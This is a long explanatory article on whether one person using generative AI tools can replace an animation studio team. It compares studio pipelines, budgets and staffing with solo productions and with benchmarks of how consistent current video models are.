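# Can one person with generative AI replace an animation production team?

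## How an animated series is made and what one person is said to be able to do

Artists make every image in an animated series by drawing it or posing computer models, rather than by filming actors. A television episode usually lasts 12 to 24 minutes. Studios make episodes in a production pipeline, an ordered set of stages from script to final sound. Specialists work at each stage, and there can be hundreds of them in total. Generative AI models, which produce images, video clips, voices or music from a person's instructions, can now do some of this work. Some film-makers who use them predict that one person directing these models will soon do all of it.

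### Writing and planning an episode

*The Simpsons* is a convenient example because its episodes run for 22 minutes and journalists have followed their production several times. According to The A.V. Club's *Producer Al Jean explains how an episode of The Simpsons comes together*, an episode starts as a minute-long pitch from a writer to the show's senior staff. If they like it, the writer drafts a script, the cast reads it aloud around a table, and the actors record their lines before anyone draws. Japanese studios add an outline before the script. *Japanese Animation in 2021* (Takahashi, Salvati and Bauer, 2021), a conference course on working practice at the Tokyo studio Toei Animation, describes an outline about a fifth as long as the finished script. A head writer oversees the whole series, and a separate scriptwriter writes each episode.

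Meanwhile, a character designer draws the cast, an art director sets the style of the backgrounds, and a colour director chooses the colours. Much of this work is for character consistency, which means keeping a character's face, proportions and clothes the same from shot to shot even though dozens of people draw it. In *Working at Home, with the Simpsons* (Moltenbrey, 2020), Michael Atniel, an animator on *The Simpsons*, explains that each character has its own construction and a fixed ratio of head to hand. Artists copy these from model sheets until the proportions become second nature. Atniel still finds Moe the bartender hard to animate because of his neck.

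The next step is the storyboard, a sequence of drawings that plans each shot. A shot is a continuous piece of film between two cuts, usually a few seconds long. Beside each drawing, the storyboard artist notes the shot's length, action, dialogue and music. Takahashi and colleagues estimate that the storyboard determines 80% of the final picture. The artist also has some freedom to rewrite the script. In one episode of Toei's *Butt Detective*, the order of the lines changed between script and storyboard, and one line was dropped.

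An editor then makes an animatic by timing the drawings to the recorded voices and adding rough music and effects. In *Animation*, a practitioner's account of American television work, Bravo describes four versions of the animatic. The director and editor work out the timing together, the third version locks the length of the episode, and the fourth goes to the overseas studio that will animate it.

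*AnimAgents* (2025), a study that drew on interviews with six creative directors and six independent animators, divides pre-production into ideation, script, design, storyboard and animatic, with revisions throughout. Takahashi and colleagues estimate that these stages take a small staff between three months and a year. Most of the creative direction happens here, before anyone has drawn a finished frame. It involves deciding what the story, characters, acting, timing and look should be, and judging whether each result achieves it.

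### Drawing, colouring and finishing it

The production stage takes most of the people and money. In drawn animation it begins with the layout, a full plan of one shot that sets the framing, the perspective and the characters' positions. A freelance animator interviewed for Beneath the Tangles' *Behind the Curtain on Kageki Shojo* (2021) tries to finish at least one layout a day. At one a day, 30 shots of a single episode take a month.

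Key animators then draw the important poses. They also fill in a time sheet, which charts when each drawing appears, when a character speaks and how the camera moves. An animation director corrects their drawings so that the characters look consistent. Other artists draw the in-betweens, which carry the movement from one key pose to the next. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Cel-Animation*, call in-betweening mechanically straightforward but among the most labour-intensive tasks in the craft. It takes so much labour because an episode needs so many drawings. Toei Animation's *World-class ability to plan and produce* gives an average of 3,000 to 4,500 for one television episode. An ambitious episode can take several times that, and Anime Corner's *Witch Hat Atelier Used as Many as '20,000 Drawings' in Episode 5* reports as many as 20,000 for one episode of a 2026 series.

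Clean-up artists remove stray lines and dots and colour the drawings on a computer, while background artists paint the settings. Compositors combine characters, backgrounds and effects into the final image, and often someone notices a fault at this stage and sends the shot back.

Studios send much of the repetitive work abroad. For *The Simpsons*, artists in Los Angeles draw the storyboards, the designs and the main poses. A studio in Seoul called Akom turns the storyboards, colour instructions and voice tracks into an episode, typically within three months, according to Time's *South Korean Cartoonists Cry Foul Over The Simpsons*. AI film-makers want a model to do roughly the same job of turning detailed instructions into finished footage.

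In 3D animation, modellers build each character once as a digital puppet and riggers add the controls that move it. Animators pose the puppet, and the software calculates the frames between poses, so nobody draws in-betweens. Takahashi and colleagues write that quality varies less from shot to shot, but the initial cost is high and anything unusual is harder to handle.

In Japan, sound comes last, and actors record their lines to the finished picture. A composer, a sound-effects editor and a sound director complete the track, and an editor adjusts the final rhythm of the shots. Post-production needs few people and takes from a few days to a month, but it is expensive for such a small stage.

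### People, time and money

Staff counts vary depending on who is included. Kazuya Masumoto, a producer at the Japanese studio Trigger, told a festival audience that 200 to 300 professionals work on one episode of anime (Otaku USA, 2019). Moltenbrey puts the staff of *The Simpsons* in 2020 at about 200, but they worked on several episodes at once. An older news story reprinted on the fan site Lard Lad puts the show's Korean team at about 120 animators and technicians per episode.

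At the low end, Kyoto Animation made all of *Miss Kobayashi's Dragon Maid S* with 35 key animators and supervisors, not counting the people who did in-betweens, colour, backgrounds and sound. Typical productions use far more people in those roles, according to Sakuga Blog's *Rebuilding Kyoto Animation’s Unique Production Pipeline* (2021).

Schedules are long because many steps have to happen in order. On a press visit during the twenty-third season of *The Simpsons*, Catlin heard that an episode takes nine months. Widad Noureddine, a producer at the Japanese studio Massket, told Eisenbeis and Macdonald in *Is it Really Impossible to Make a Living as an Animator* that a 12-episode series takes one to two years.

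Costs are easier to establish in France, where the national film centre, the CNC, publishes them. CNC's *Le marché de l'animation 2019* (2020) gives €805,200 for an hour of television animation, up 42.5% in ten years. CNC's *Le marché de l'animation en 2021* (2022) counts 357 hours with total budgets of €314.5 million, or about €880,000 an hour and €320,000 for a 22-minute episode. For Japan, Rifle's *Japan* relayed a magazine's estimate of 31.2 million yen (about $224,000) for an ordinary 24-minute episode. Masumoto's ideal budget, which would pay everyone properly, was 50 million yen. The most expensive television episodes now reach 300 million yen, or $1.9 million, according to the studio head Nao Hirasawa in Anime Corner's *The Costs of Anime*. Budgets for cheaper shows have risen only modestly, so an average does not show the widening gap between them and the most expensive ones.

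Dupré's *How much costs a CGI TV show*, a worked budget on the blog of a company that sells production software, gives the most useful breakdown by stage. It plans 52 twelve-minute 3D episodes, released weekly, for a little over €4 million before payroll taxes. The total is rough, because the layout cost is twice what Dupré's own headcount and day rate imply. Each episode has about 200 shots. An animator is expected to finish six seconds of film a day, so the weekly release needs 20 animators, plus five more to redo rejected work. Thirteen people do the layouts and ten do the compositing.

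Dupré's quotas imply that storyboard, animatic, layout, animation and compositing for one 12-minute episode take about 265 working days. At eight hours a day, that is roughly 175 hours for each finished minute, not counting writing, design, modelling, supervision or sound. One person with the skills for all five stages, working at the same speed, would need more than a year to complete them.

Few people have all those skills. Junji Murata, president of the studio Maho Film, told Eisenbeis and Macdonald that an animator needs three to five years to become halfway competent and ten to become fully competent. He compares animators to actors, and a tool that draws well can't obviously do the acting part of the job.

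### The claim, and what "replace" might mean

The director of *Hell Grind*, a feature film that about fifteen people made with AI tools, has said that the future is one person making a whole film. Jeffrey Katzenberg's better-known forecast is more modest. Katzenberg chaired Walt Disney Studios during its revival in the 1980s and early 1990s, co-founded DreamWorks, and later founded Quibi, a streaming service that closed in 2020 after seven months. He made the forecast at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum in Singapore on 9 November 2023, and reports of his words differ slightly. Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* quotes him as saying that "it took 500 artists five years to make a world-class animated movie" and then, "I don’t think it will take 10% of that three years from now." Bloomberg's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says*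 (2023) gives the vaguer baseline of "500 artists and years".

The Bloomberg headline and TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI* are both about cost, but the quoted sentences are about artists and years and don't mention money. Five hundred artists working for five years is 2,500 artist-years, and a tenth of that is 250. If Katzenberg meant a tenth of the crew and also a tenth of the schedule, as in Cartoon Brew's headline, the film would take 50 artists six months, or 25 artist-years. Either way, he was forecasting a much smaller studio, and a lone film-maker would still need at least 25 years.

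The three years ended on 9 November 2026. Whether Katzenberg was right depends partly on what counts as "world-class", since a small crew can easily make a film if its quality doesn't matter.

People who argue about AI "replacing" an animation team often mean different things. Some mean that one person could make the same product, an episode that a broadcaster would accept in place of a studio's. Others mean that one person could make a simpler product that viewers would happily watch instead, or that people would still work in teams but the industry would need fewer of them for each hour of animation. The *Hell Grind* director's remark sounds like a promise of the same product, while Katzenberg was talking about fewer people.

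To show that one person can make the same product as a studio, somebody has to compare the finished work with a studio's. The claim that one person can make a simpler product depends on whether that product finds an audience. Claims that a production needs fewer people require hours per finished minute, which is the total hours everyone on the production worked divided by its running time in minutes. A production can pass one of these tests and fail the others. In 2023 Netflix released *Dog and Boy*, an anime short with AI-generated backgrounds, and described it as an experiment to help with the industry's labour shortage. The short is relevant to how many people an hour of anime needs, but it is hardly any evidence about whether one person could make it.

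### What one person could do before generative AI

People made animated films alone long before they had AI, and some were very good. Makoto Shinkai wrote, directed and animated *Voices of a Distant Star* (2002), a 25-minute science-fiction film, on a home computer with ordinary commercial software. He has said that production took seven months, although he made the first drawing about a year and a half before the premiere. A friend composed the music, and Shinkai and his fiancée voiced the two characters until professional actors re-recorded the parts for the DVD. The jury of the Japan Media Arts Festival, which gave the film an award, judged that it more than met the standards of animation for cinemas. Reviewers admired the backgrounds and the light but found the character designs generic.

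In 2002, one gifted person could make something the length of a television episode, but a season of twelve episodes at Shinkai's pace would have taken seven years.

The Latvian director Gints Zilbalodis went further with *Away* (2019), a feature-length 3D film that he made alone, including the music, in three and a half years. He had no script or storyboards, and told Cineuropa in *Gints Zilbalodis • Director of Away* (2019) that he didn't need them because he had no crew. People underrate how much work this avoids. Much of a studio's paperwork, including model sheets, layouts and time sheets, exists so that one specialist can tell another what to do, and a person working alone can skip a lot of it.

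Zilbalodis also chose a story that one person could animate. In Short of the Week's *Gints Zilbalodis Interview*, he says he planned it around things that are quick to animate, with few characters and hardly any crowds. The one crowd scene is full of cats. He first wanted to design each cat separately, but decided that identical cats suited the story better and copied one many times. The film has no dialogue. Its budget was smaller than that of some Latvian shorts, and it won an award at Annecy, the main festival for animation.

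Zilbalodis did not want to repeat the experience. He told the same interviewer that he could do all the jobs but was not very good at any of them, and that better people would improve the next film. For *Flow* (2024) he had about five people in his own studio and another 20 animators in France and Belgium. The film took five years and cost €3.5 million, according to CEE Animation's *CEEA Talks*. A typical European animated feature costs €8 to 12 million, according to Latvia.eu. *Flow* includes the difficult things he had left out of *Away*, above all water, and animators posed every animal by hand. It won the Academy Award for best animated feature.

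*Flow* makes Katzenberg's forecast harder to interpret. Twenty-five people working for five years is at most 125 artist-years, a twentieth of his baseline. Doubling that to include sound staff and concept artists still gives only a tenth. A small European crew therefore reached his target two years early, without generative AI in the character animation, by making a film with no speech, no human characters and a stylised look. If a tiny crew makes a feature with AI, crew size alone will not show how much of the saving came from AI and how much from choosing a simpler film.

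Hand-drawn animation is harder for one person to make. Michel Gagné, a veteran effects animator, has worked for 14 years on *The Saga of Rex*, a 60-minute film. Cartoon Brew's *Michel Gagné Unveils The First Trailer For ‘The Saga Of Rex’* reports that only one other person, an in-betweener named Seung Kim, contributed to the images. Gagné expects to finish the sound by the end of 2026 and release the film in 2027. He has worked on it part time, taking studio jobs to pay for it. On his website, he estimated that he had done about three years of full-time work and planned three more. Six full-time years for a 60-minute film is ten minutes a year, even for an animator with his experience.

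In February 2023 the Corridor Crew, a visual-effects studio with a large YouTube channel, tried to make an animated short, *Anime Rock, Paper, Scissors*, without drawing it. TechRadar's *Move over, Disney* describes the method. The crew filmed a performance on phones in front of a green screen, then turned the footage into drawings with an image model they had trained on the style of one anime film, *Vampire Hunter D: Bloodlust*. The images flickered from frame to frame, so the crew smoothed them with a standard effect in a video editor. They called the accompanying video "Did we just change animation forever" and said the technique could democratise the industry. Samuel Deats, who directed Netflix's *Castlevania*, disagreed publicly, and many professional animators were outraged, in part over copyright and jobs.

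Corridor's short was a weak test of the one-person claim. A team of effects professionals made it, and TechRadar thought it less polished than the best series. The outlet expected such tools to help couples of creators get small series made, much as self-publishing does for books, but did not expect them to compete with Pixar. The short did show that a model could take over much of the work between key drawing and colour when somebody supplied the movement. To do that, the crew had to perform and film every shot.

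## How AI tools turn a script into finished shots

The Corridor Crew had to act out every shot because their image model redrew one frame at a time and could not produce movement. With a video model, which can, a person describes a shot in words, usually attaches some pictures, and gets back a few seconds of video, often with speech and sound effects. Each attempt is called a generation. Getting one attractive clip this way is now easy, but a series needs hundreds of clips that look like they come from the same show, and most of the remaining work goes into making them consistent.

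### How a video model makes a clip

Most current video models are diffusion models or close relatives of them. To train one, engineers take millions of real, captioned clips, mix each with random noise, and adjust a neural network until it can estimate how to get from the mixture back to the clip at every level of noise. In a common version, the mixture is (1 − t) × clip + t × noise, where t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise).

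To make a new clip, the software starts with random static. A neural network estimates how to change the static into a clean clip that fits the prompt, and the software makes a small part of that change. This repeats, typically a few dozen times, with the early steps setting the composition and broad movement and the later ones the texture. The process works on a compressed version of the video, which a second network then expands into full pictures.

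The frames match each other because of a mechanism called attention. The software cuts the compressed clip into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a fraction of a second. At every step, the network updates each patch using information from the others, giving more weight to the relevant ones. A patch of a character's cheek in the first second affects the cheek in the last second, so the same face emerges from the noise throughout the clip. Another network turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the video network uses in a similar way to update every patch. In many models, reference images become extra patches that the network uses but does not change.

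Attention needs much more computation as clips get longer, because the number of pairs of patches grows with the square of the clip's length. Companies have still raised the maximum length. Seedance 2.5, from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, doubled it from 15 to 30 seconds in July 2026 (ByteDance Seed, 2026, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*). Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reached 30 seconds in October. Google's low-cost model has a maximum of 15 seconds (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). At 30 seconds per clip, a 22-minute episode would still need at least 44 clips, even if every one came out perfectly.

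### Why characters and places drift

Each clip starts from new noise. A prompt for a girl with short black hair and a yellow raincoat could describe many different girls, and the noise largely determines which one appears. Attention keeps her appearance consistent within a clip, but nothing links her to the next clip unless the creator provides that link.

A 3D studio keeps a character consistent by using the same character file in every shot. A studio that draws its animation uses model sheets and an animation director who enforces them. A video model's weights contain general patterns of what faces and rooms look like, but the model has no stored 3D character and no record of the clips it has already made, so a character's appearance can change between clips. Places change for the same reason. If the camera leaves a kitchen and a later clip returns to it, the model generates a new kitchen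 that fits the description.

*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 video systems on short scripts with several shots. One system, which generates each shot independently, had the second-highest score for the beauty of its pictures, 96.8 out of 100, but scored 47.4 for keeping people and objects the same across shots. Every other system scored above 80 on that measure.

*EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attempts to keep shots consistent into three designs. Some systems first make a consistent set of still images and then animate each one. Others remove the noise from all the shots together so that attention covers the cuts, but this limits how long the sequence can be. A third group generates the shots in order and feeds earlier ones into later ones, which allows small changes to accumulate. In tests on sequences of up to 50 shots, where a character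 could be absent for as many as 48, existing methods got sharply worse as the gap between appearances grew. The tests used open research models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones. However, a 12-minute episode in Dupré's budget has 200 shots, and a minor character can easily be absent for more than 48 of them.

### Four remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to keep a character consistent between shots is the model sheet, which animation studios have long used. The creator makes pictures of each character from several angles, settles on one version, and attaches it to every prompt. Kling's newest image model can help because it makes up to ten related images from one prompt, according to Laguilles's *Kling launches Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026). Google's model accepts six reference images, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), and Seedance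 2.5 accepts 30, along with ten video clips and ten audio clips.

He and colleagues measured how much this helps. Their system, EntityMem, makes a portrait of each character before generating any video, rejects faulty portraits, and supplies the right ones for each shot. They built it on an earlier system that carries whole frames forward instead. With portraits, the score for how well characters matched their descriptions rose from 0.452 to 0.740 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the intended characters appeared in a shot 97% of the time instead of 85%. Objects did slightly worse. When a language model judged whether characters stayed recognisable from shot to shot, the score rose from 0.226 to 0.406, a big improvement but still a poor result. *Complementary Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Consistent Long-Form Video Generation* (2026) describes a way to assemble the references for each shot from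 the script, so the creator doesn't have to choose them by hand.

The best commercial models also make mistakes with reference images. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on test in the Chinese trade press from November 2026, gave four current models six pictures for a scene at a fruit stall. Seedance 2.5 lost a scooter and turned a U-shaped magnet round. Kling 4.0 gave the scales a green base and a different reading, and Vidu Q4 Preview got the parasol wrong. Wan 3.0 copied the props most faithfully, but a melon's flesh changed from white to red partway through. All four made mistakes, though one scene is not enough to rank them.

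Designing characters with AI tools costs little. *How much does it cost to make an AI animated episode* (2026), by invideo, which sells an AI video tool, says that settling a character's look took about five generations per character "at ~$9.78 each". The $9.78 could be the price per character or per generation, so four characters cost either about $39 or about $196.

**Fixed frames.** A creator can also supply a picture as the first frame of a clip, or pictures for both the first and last frames. The model then fills in the movement, much as an in-betweener does between two key drawings. *MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scripts of 2 to 15 shots. The open model LTX-2.3 scored 64.40 out of 100 from text alone and 72.63 when given a storyboard image for each shot. That put it about level with the commercial Kling 3.0, which scored 72.25 from text. Some of the researchers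 work at Alibaba, which makes both the image model that drew the storyboards and one of the competing video models, but the gain is large enough that I would be surprised if it disappeared in an independent test.

This method requires an approved still for every shot. The character must already look right in the still, so the creator has to work out consistency in images, where each attempt is cheap. For 300 shots, the creator needs 300 stills, or up to 600 if the last frames are fixed too. If a shot's first and last frames don't fit together, the model has to morph one into the other. According to TrustList, Google's model limits clips with both frames fixed to three to ten seconds.

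**Fine-tuning**, or further training, can build a character into the model, so that the character's name in a prompt produces the right design. Engineers usually leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called a low-rank adapter. *Neural Controlled Directional Frame Generation for Sprite Animation* (2026) describes an adapter that fits a general video model to cartoons, and Google fine-tuned its models for the short film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. The creator needs a good set of drawings before training starts, and has to train again if the design changes. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights, which most leading companies don't release. Creators who needed the weights used to have to settle for a worse model, but MiniMax H3, whose weights anyone can download, came within a point of first place in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

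In **video-to-video** generation, the creator supplies a rough clip that sets the movement and timing, and the model redraws it. Corridor did this with phone footage. Seedance 2.5 accepts a clay render, which is a 3D animation without colour or texture. Kling 4.0 accepts either a clay render or a video that records only how far each point is from the camera, according to 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*.

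It gives the most control over acting but takes the most labour, because somebody has to perform or animate every shot. The director Luc Besson plans to make an animated film, *The Furious Five*, this way. *在人物一致性、画面稳定性和镜头连贯性上技术优势明显* (杨, 2026) quotes the head of Besson's studio as saying that filming actors normally will be enough, without a motion-capture stage or green screen. That would remove most of the animators but keep the cast and some of the crew.

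### Tools for the rest of the pipeline

Work usually begins with a language model, which can draft a script and break it into a shot list. A video model can take a detailed list. In the lists Huang and colleagues used, each shot has a start and end time, camera angle, framing, camera movement, action and transition to the next shot. Characters and scenes keep the same labels throughout.

Language models produce such lists quickly, but people discard many of them. Wei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 draft 2,200 scripts, and six experts kept 286 after removing repetitive scripts, awkward transitions and invented details. The experts were choosing varied test material rather than good stories, so this 13% is only a rough indication of the share a writer would keep. A study by He and colleagues found that language models had trouble deciding which characters should appear in which shots, so the researchers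 took that structure from existing films and programmes instead.

A creator who can draw has a different set of tools. Studios have long wanted automatic in-betweening. In *Putting the AI in the Animation Industry* (Hogg, 2024), Hank Driskill of the effects company Cinesite said that a program that drew in-betweens in a particular animator's style was certainly coming, but that its users would be stuck with that style. *Sketch Animation* (2025), a survey of the research, already describes in-betweening as semi-automated.

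*ToonComposer* (2025) presents a model that does in-betweening and colouring in one step. The artist supplies a few key sketches and one coloured frame, and the model returns a finished colour sequence. The artist can add sketches where the movement needs more control. The model takes a lot of computing power to run, and it needs somebody who can draw a good key pose. *Neural Controlled Directional Frame Generation for Sprite Animation* criticises ToonCrafter, an earlier model of this type, for random variation in its results, because a production needs to be able to reproduce a frame exactly.

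In 3D animation, animators have to rework the computer's in-between frames by hand to make the movement expressive. *Adaptive Interpolation-Synthesis for Motion In-Betweening on Keyframe-Based Animation* (2026) presents a network that learns from earlier episodes how animators move a particular character. Someone making a first episode alone has no earlier episodes to train it on.

The creator then generates synthetic voices, or does this first if following the American practice of recording dialogue before animating. Some video models generate the voice, lip movements and picture together. Wei and colleagues found that both commercial and open models still struggle to match sound closely to the picture. The best of the five commercial models had a word error rate of 0.49, or roughly one mistake for every two words of scripted dialogue. The scripts covered six languages, and the transcription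 software may have caused some of the errors. Characters' voices also changed between shots.

Adding the sound afterwards did much worse in the same test, but the test used a sound-effects model, so the result is weak evidence about dedicated voice tools. A creator can generate the lines with such a tool, or record an actor, and attach the audio to the video prompt. Separate lip-sync tools redraw the mouth in a finished clip. Music is easier, since a creator can discard any music that came with the clips and lay one generated track over the edited episode.

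### How consistent the 2026 models are

In a November 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues ran 250 scripts for four- or eight-second videos through all 14 systems. They ran another 50 scripts, for 15-second videos, through the nine systems that can make clips that long, and scored 3,950 videos in all. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100, for the 250 scripts for shorter videos. The three consistency columns include only videos with at least two shots.

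| System | Overall | Same people and objects | Same background | Same face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 79.6 | 94.1 | 86.1 | 78.3 |
| MiniMax H3 | 78.9 | 93.1 | 88.6 | 65.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 74.3 | 92.0 | 85.8 | 58.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | 71.1 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 57.9 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 71.0 | 91.3 | 82.5 | 57.9 |
| VideoGen-of-Thought (independent shots) | 60.0 | 47.4 | 41.6 | 48.1 |

Clothes and props now stay fairly consistent from one shot to the next, but faces don't. The models worked from text alone, so a creator who also gives them reference sheets should get better results. However, keeping a few shots consistent over eight seconds is far easier than doing so for 200 shots in an episode. The overall ranking agreed closely with people's preferences, with a correlation of 0.87, but agreement on individual videos was much weaker for the consistency of people and objects.

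The systems had more trouble with camera instructions than their overall scores suggest. They scored 76.0 for eye-level views and 73.6 for a still camera, but 26.6 for tracking shots, in which the camera moves with its subject, and 14.3 for tilted angles. They also rendered 46% of requested dissolves as hard cuts. An editor can add a dissolve in seconds, but if the camera angle is wrong, the filmmaker has to generate the shot again or accept a plainer one.

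Seedance 2.0 also scored highest in Wei and colleagues' May benchmark, with 75.92. Its score fell from 76.8 on realistic prompts to 74.5 on prompts with fictional or impossible subjects and scenes, and all the other systems scored lower on those prompts too. That matters for animation, which shows such subjects more often than live action does. *PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined continuity of action and feeling, and found that even good-looking videos often reset a character's physical state at a cut, changed the mood abruptly, or had people looking in the wrong direction.

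Newer models have already replaced some of these, and OpenAI has closed Sora. None of the three benchmarks has scores for Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 or Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. DoNews reports that in early November Google's model topped two Arena leaderboards, which rank models by users' votes. In DoNews's own tests, which did not include Google's model, Seedance 2.5 was best at a fight, an emotional performance and a nine-step dance, while Kling 4.0 left out one of the dance steps.

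### How many attempts a shot takes

Because results vary, creators generate a shot several times and keep the best. Chinese film-makers call this "drawing cards", after the random prizes in mobile games. *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (铑科技, 2026) calls it one of the biggest obstacles to industrial production.

If each generation has a probability p of being usable, the creator makes one attempt and has to start again with probability 1 − p. The average number of attempts N therefore satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. The totals below are for an episode of 300 shots, assuming the creator spends five minutes on each clip to watch it, compare it with the others and adjust the prompt. The last column assumes five-second clips at about $0.07 a second, TrustList's figure for Google's model.

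| Usable share p | Attempts per shot | Clips | Hours of review | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 1,200 | 100 | about $420 |
| 5% | 20 | 6,000 | 500 | about $2,100 |

The creator's time costs far more than the computing. At Dupré's ratio of shots to minutes, 300 shots make an 18-minute episode, so review alone takes 5.5 to 28 hours per finished minute.

At p = 25%, a shot takes four attempts on average, but about 17 of the 300 would need more than ten. The total also rises if some shots are harder than others. If half succeed 40% of the time and half 10% of the time, the average chance is still 25%, but the episode takes 1,875 clips instead of 1,200. A creator who tests a model on easy shots will therefore underestimate the work. Creators also have a strong reason to write hard shots out of the script, as Zilbalodis did with crowds.

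Longer clips help less than they seem to, because every shot in them has to come out right. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) tested Kling 4.0 on its release and, in *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, describes the old routine of generating a few seconds at a time, picking the best clips and splicing them together. The reviewer thinks 30 seconds comes close to a whole scene. But if a 30-second clip contains six shots and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, all six are right only 26% of the time. Otherwise, the creator has to keep only the good parts or repair the bad ones. ByteDance Seed says that Seedance 2.5 can edit a chosen stretch of a clip, and a repair that works would save far more work than a longer clip does.

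invideo's page has the most detailed count of attempts, and these are the seller's own figures. Two people made a three-minute episode in two days for about $950. They generated 164 clips and used 41, a selection rate of 25%. The clips were 15 seconds long and the pair used about five seconds of each one they kept, so only about 8% of the footage reached the film. They also stitched 17 of the finished shots together from two or more generations. If no clip served more than one shot, the episode has at most 24 shots and took about seven generations for each, rather than the three that invideo tells customers to plan for.

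Another production on invideo's list, a 90-second horror short, used about 400 video generations. At three to five seconds a shot, the film would have 18 to 30 shots, so roughly 5% to 8% of the generations ended up in it.

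## Zero to Hero, DRAGGLiNS and Lost Garden, series made by one person

Hugo Blendl, a Mexican animator who worked on *Rick and Morty*, makes the series *Zero to Hero* with AI tools. He reports that an 80-second episode takes him about four hours, or three hours per finished minute. Dupré's quotas imply about 175 hours per minute for a studio's 3D series, not counting writing, design and sound. If Blendl's figure is right and holds for longer episodes, the people who expect one person to replace a team are nearly right.

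Blendl supplied the figure himself, and a low number is good advertising for Higgsfield, which paid for the generations and sells access to several companies' video models through one website. He could probably have managed without the sponsorship, since 80 seconds would cost about $420 at the $315 per finished minute in invideo's *AI Filmmaking*.

The four hours are harder to believe than the cost. At the cutting pace of Dupré's series, 80 seconds would contain about 22 shots. If Blendl spent five minutes on each clip, he could get through 48 clips in four hours, or about two per shot, with no time left to write, edit or add sound. The pair who made invideo's episode generated four clips for every one they used. Blendl may judge clips much faster than that, or use long clips that contain several shots. He may also have left out the time spent on the script and the character designs, in which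 case four hours underestimates the time needed to start a new series.

Hugo Blendl has had practice at judging animation. IMDb's *Hugo Fragoso Blendl* credits him with work on 21 episodes of *Rick and Morty* between 2017 and 2021. He has no degree because Mexico had no solid animation course when he was 19, according to Tec de Monterrey's *Hugo Blendl, el caricaturista mexicano detrás de Rick and Morty*. The article covers a talk in which he advised beginners to keep drawing, to study how a thing moves before animating it, and to find a mentor who will also judge their work. Someone without those habits could use the same tools and take far longer to notice that a walk looks wrong.

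Brandon Craig's *DRAGGLiNS* tests whether one person can keep a series going. Craig makes the 3D children's show alone with AI tools. It started on YouTube on 5 April 2026 and comes out weekly. Dupré's plan needed 20 animators to deliver a 12-minute episode every week.

If Craig worked 50 hours between episodes, he would have ten hours for each minute of a five-minute episode, which is comfortable by Blendl's standard. For a 22-minute episode, he would have a little over two hours a minute, so he would have to work faster than Blendl says he works. At Blendl's speed, a 22-minute episode would take 66 hours every week, with no spare time for a character who keeps coming out wrong. A stock of finished episodes would help at the start of a season, but he would gradually use it up.

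### Every department's job

One person makes the dark-fantasy anime series *Lost Garden* without a studio or staff, doing everything from the script to the emails. In *A One-Person AI Studio Is Still a Whole Studio* (2026), the maker describes the problems that can come up in ninety minutes of work. A line of dialogue sounds false and needs rewriting. A character's eye colour changed three shots ago, and one of the reference images must be the cause. An establishing shot has been generated eleven times and is still no good. The episode also needs promoting because nobody else knows it exists, and that is a full-time job as well.

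The essay gives no hours, costs or running times for *Lost Garden*, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Blendl. It is useful for its argument about why crews exist. In a studio, the colourist, editor and sound designer can judge colour, rhythm and sound at the same time, while one person has to make those judgements one after another. Models have made it very easy to produce a hundred versions of a shot, but somebody still has to decide which belongs in the film.

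Better models could partly ease this bottleneck, although the maker concludes that no new model will. A model that gets shots right more often would leave fewer bad clips to watch and reject, and one that keeps eye colour steady would remove the need to search for the faulty reference. The maker would still have to make choices about story, rhythm and music, and one person can only make them so fast.

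The essay also explains record-keeping well. Since a video model keeps no record of a character, the maker of *Lost Garden* has to remember which picture is the official version, so that shot 4 matches shot 80, and which prompt produced the chosen look three weeks and four hundred clips ago. The maker also has to track which shots are finished, temporary or abandoned. A studio employs people to do this. The maker now sells ScreenWeaver, a planning tool for this problem, and so has a reason to make it sound severe, but the description is plausible given how characters drift between clips.

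### How long a few minutes take

The most complete figures for a solo production come from *How I turned a Romanian fairy tale into a 3D-style animated short*, Valics's post on an online animation school's forum. Valics reports spending about 16 hours on a five-minute film of Ion Creangă's "The Bear Who Was Tricked by the Fox". The extra credits cost about $15, on top of subscriptions. Valics adapted the text into modern children's English, made an identity sheet for each character, and produced the voices with ElevenLabs, a speech-generation service. Most of the clips came from Seedance, and Valics used Kling when Seedance rejected a shot.

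Valics puts the solo cost of the film at about $400 a minute, or $2,000 in all, rather than $15. That works out to roughly $120 an hour for the maker's time if the subscriptions were a small part of the total. The post compares this with $10,000 a minute for a team, a 25-fold saving, but the $10,000 includes margins, salaries and taxes. A few days earlier, Valics had put the cost of a team-made minute at $3,136, which would make the saving about eightfold.

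The film also has only 32 shots. They average more than nine seconds, while those in Dupré's series average under four, so a television episode of the same length would have more than twice as many shots to make and match. Valics accepted about 70% of the Seedance clips, while the pair at invideo kept only a quarter of theirs. Some of that difference is a matter of standards, since a maker who tolerates more faults will accept more clips. Valics admits that some finished shots have visible artifacts and puts character consistency at about 95%.

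Frank Houbre spent far longer on *Voidborn Episode Zero*, an anime prologue he made alone in late 2025. In *Production Journal*, he counts about 122 hours of work over six weeks. He had made his first prototypes five months earlier, after more than a year of learning to use image models. He had no sponsor and had never animated or acted before.

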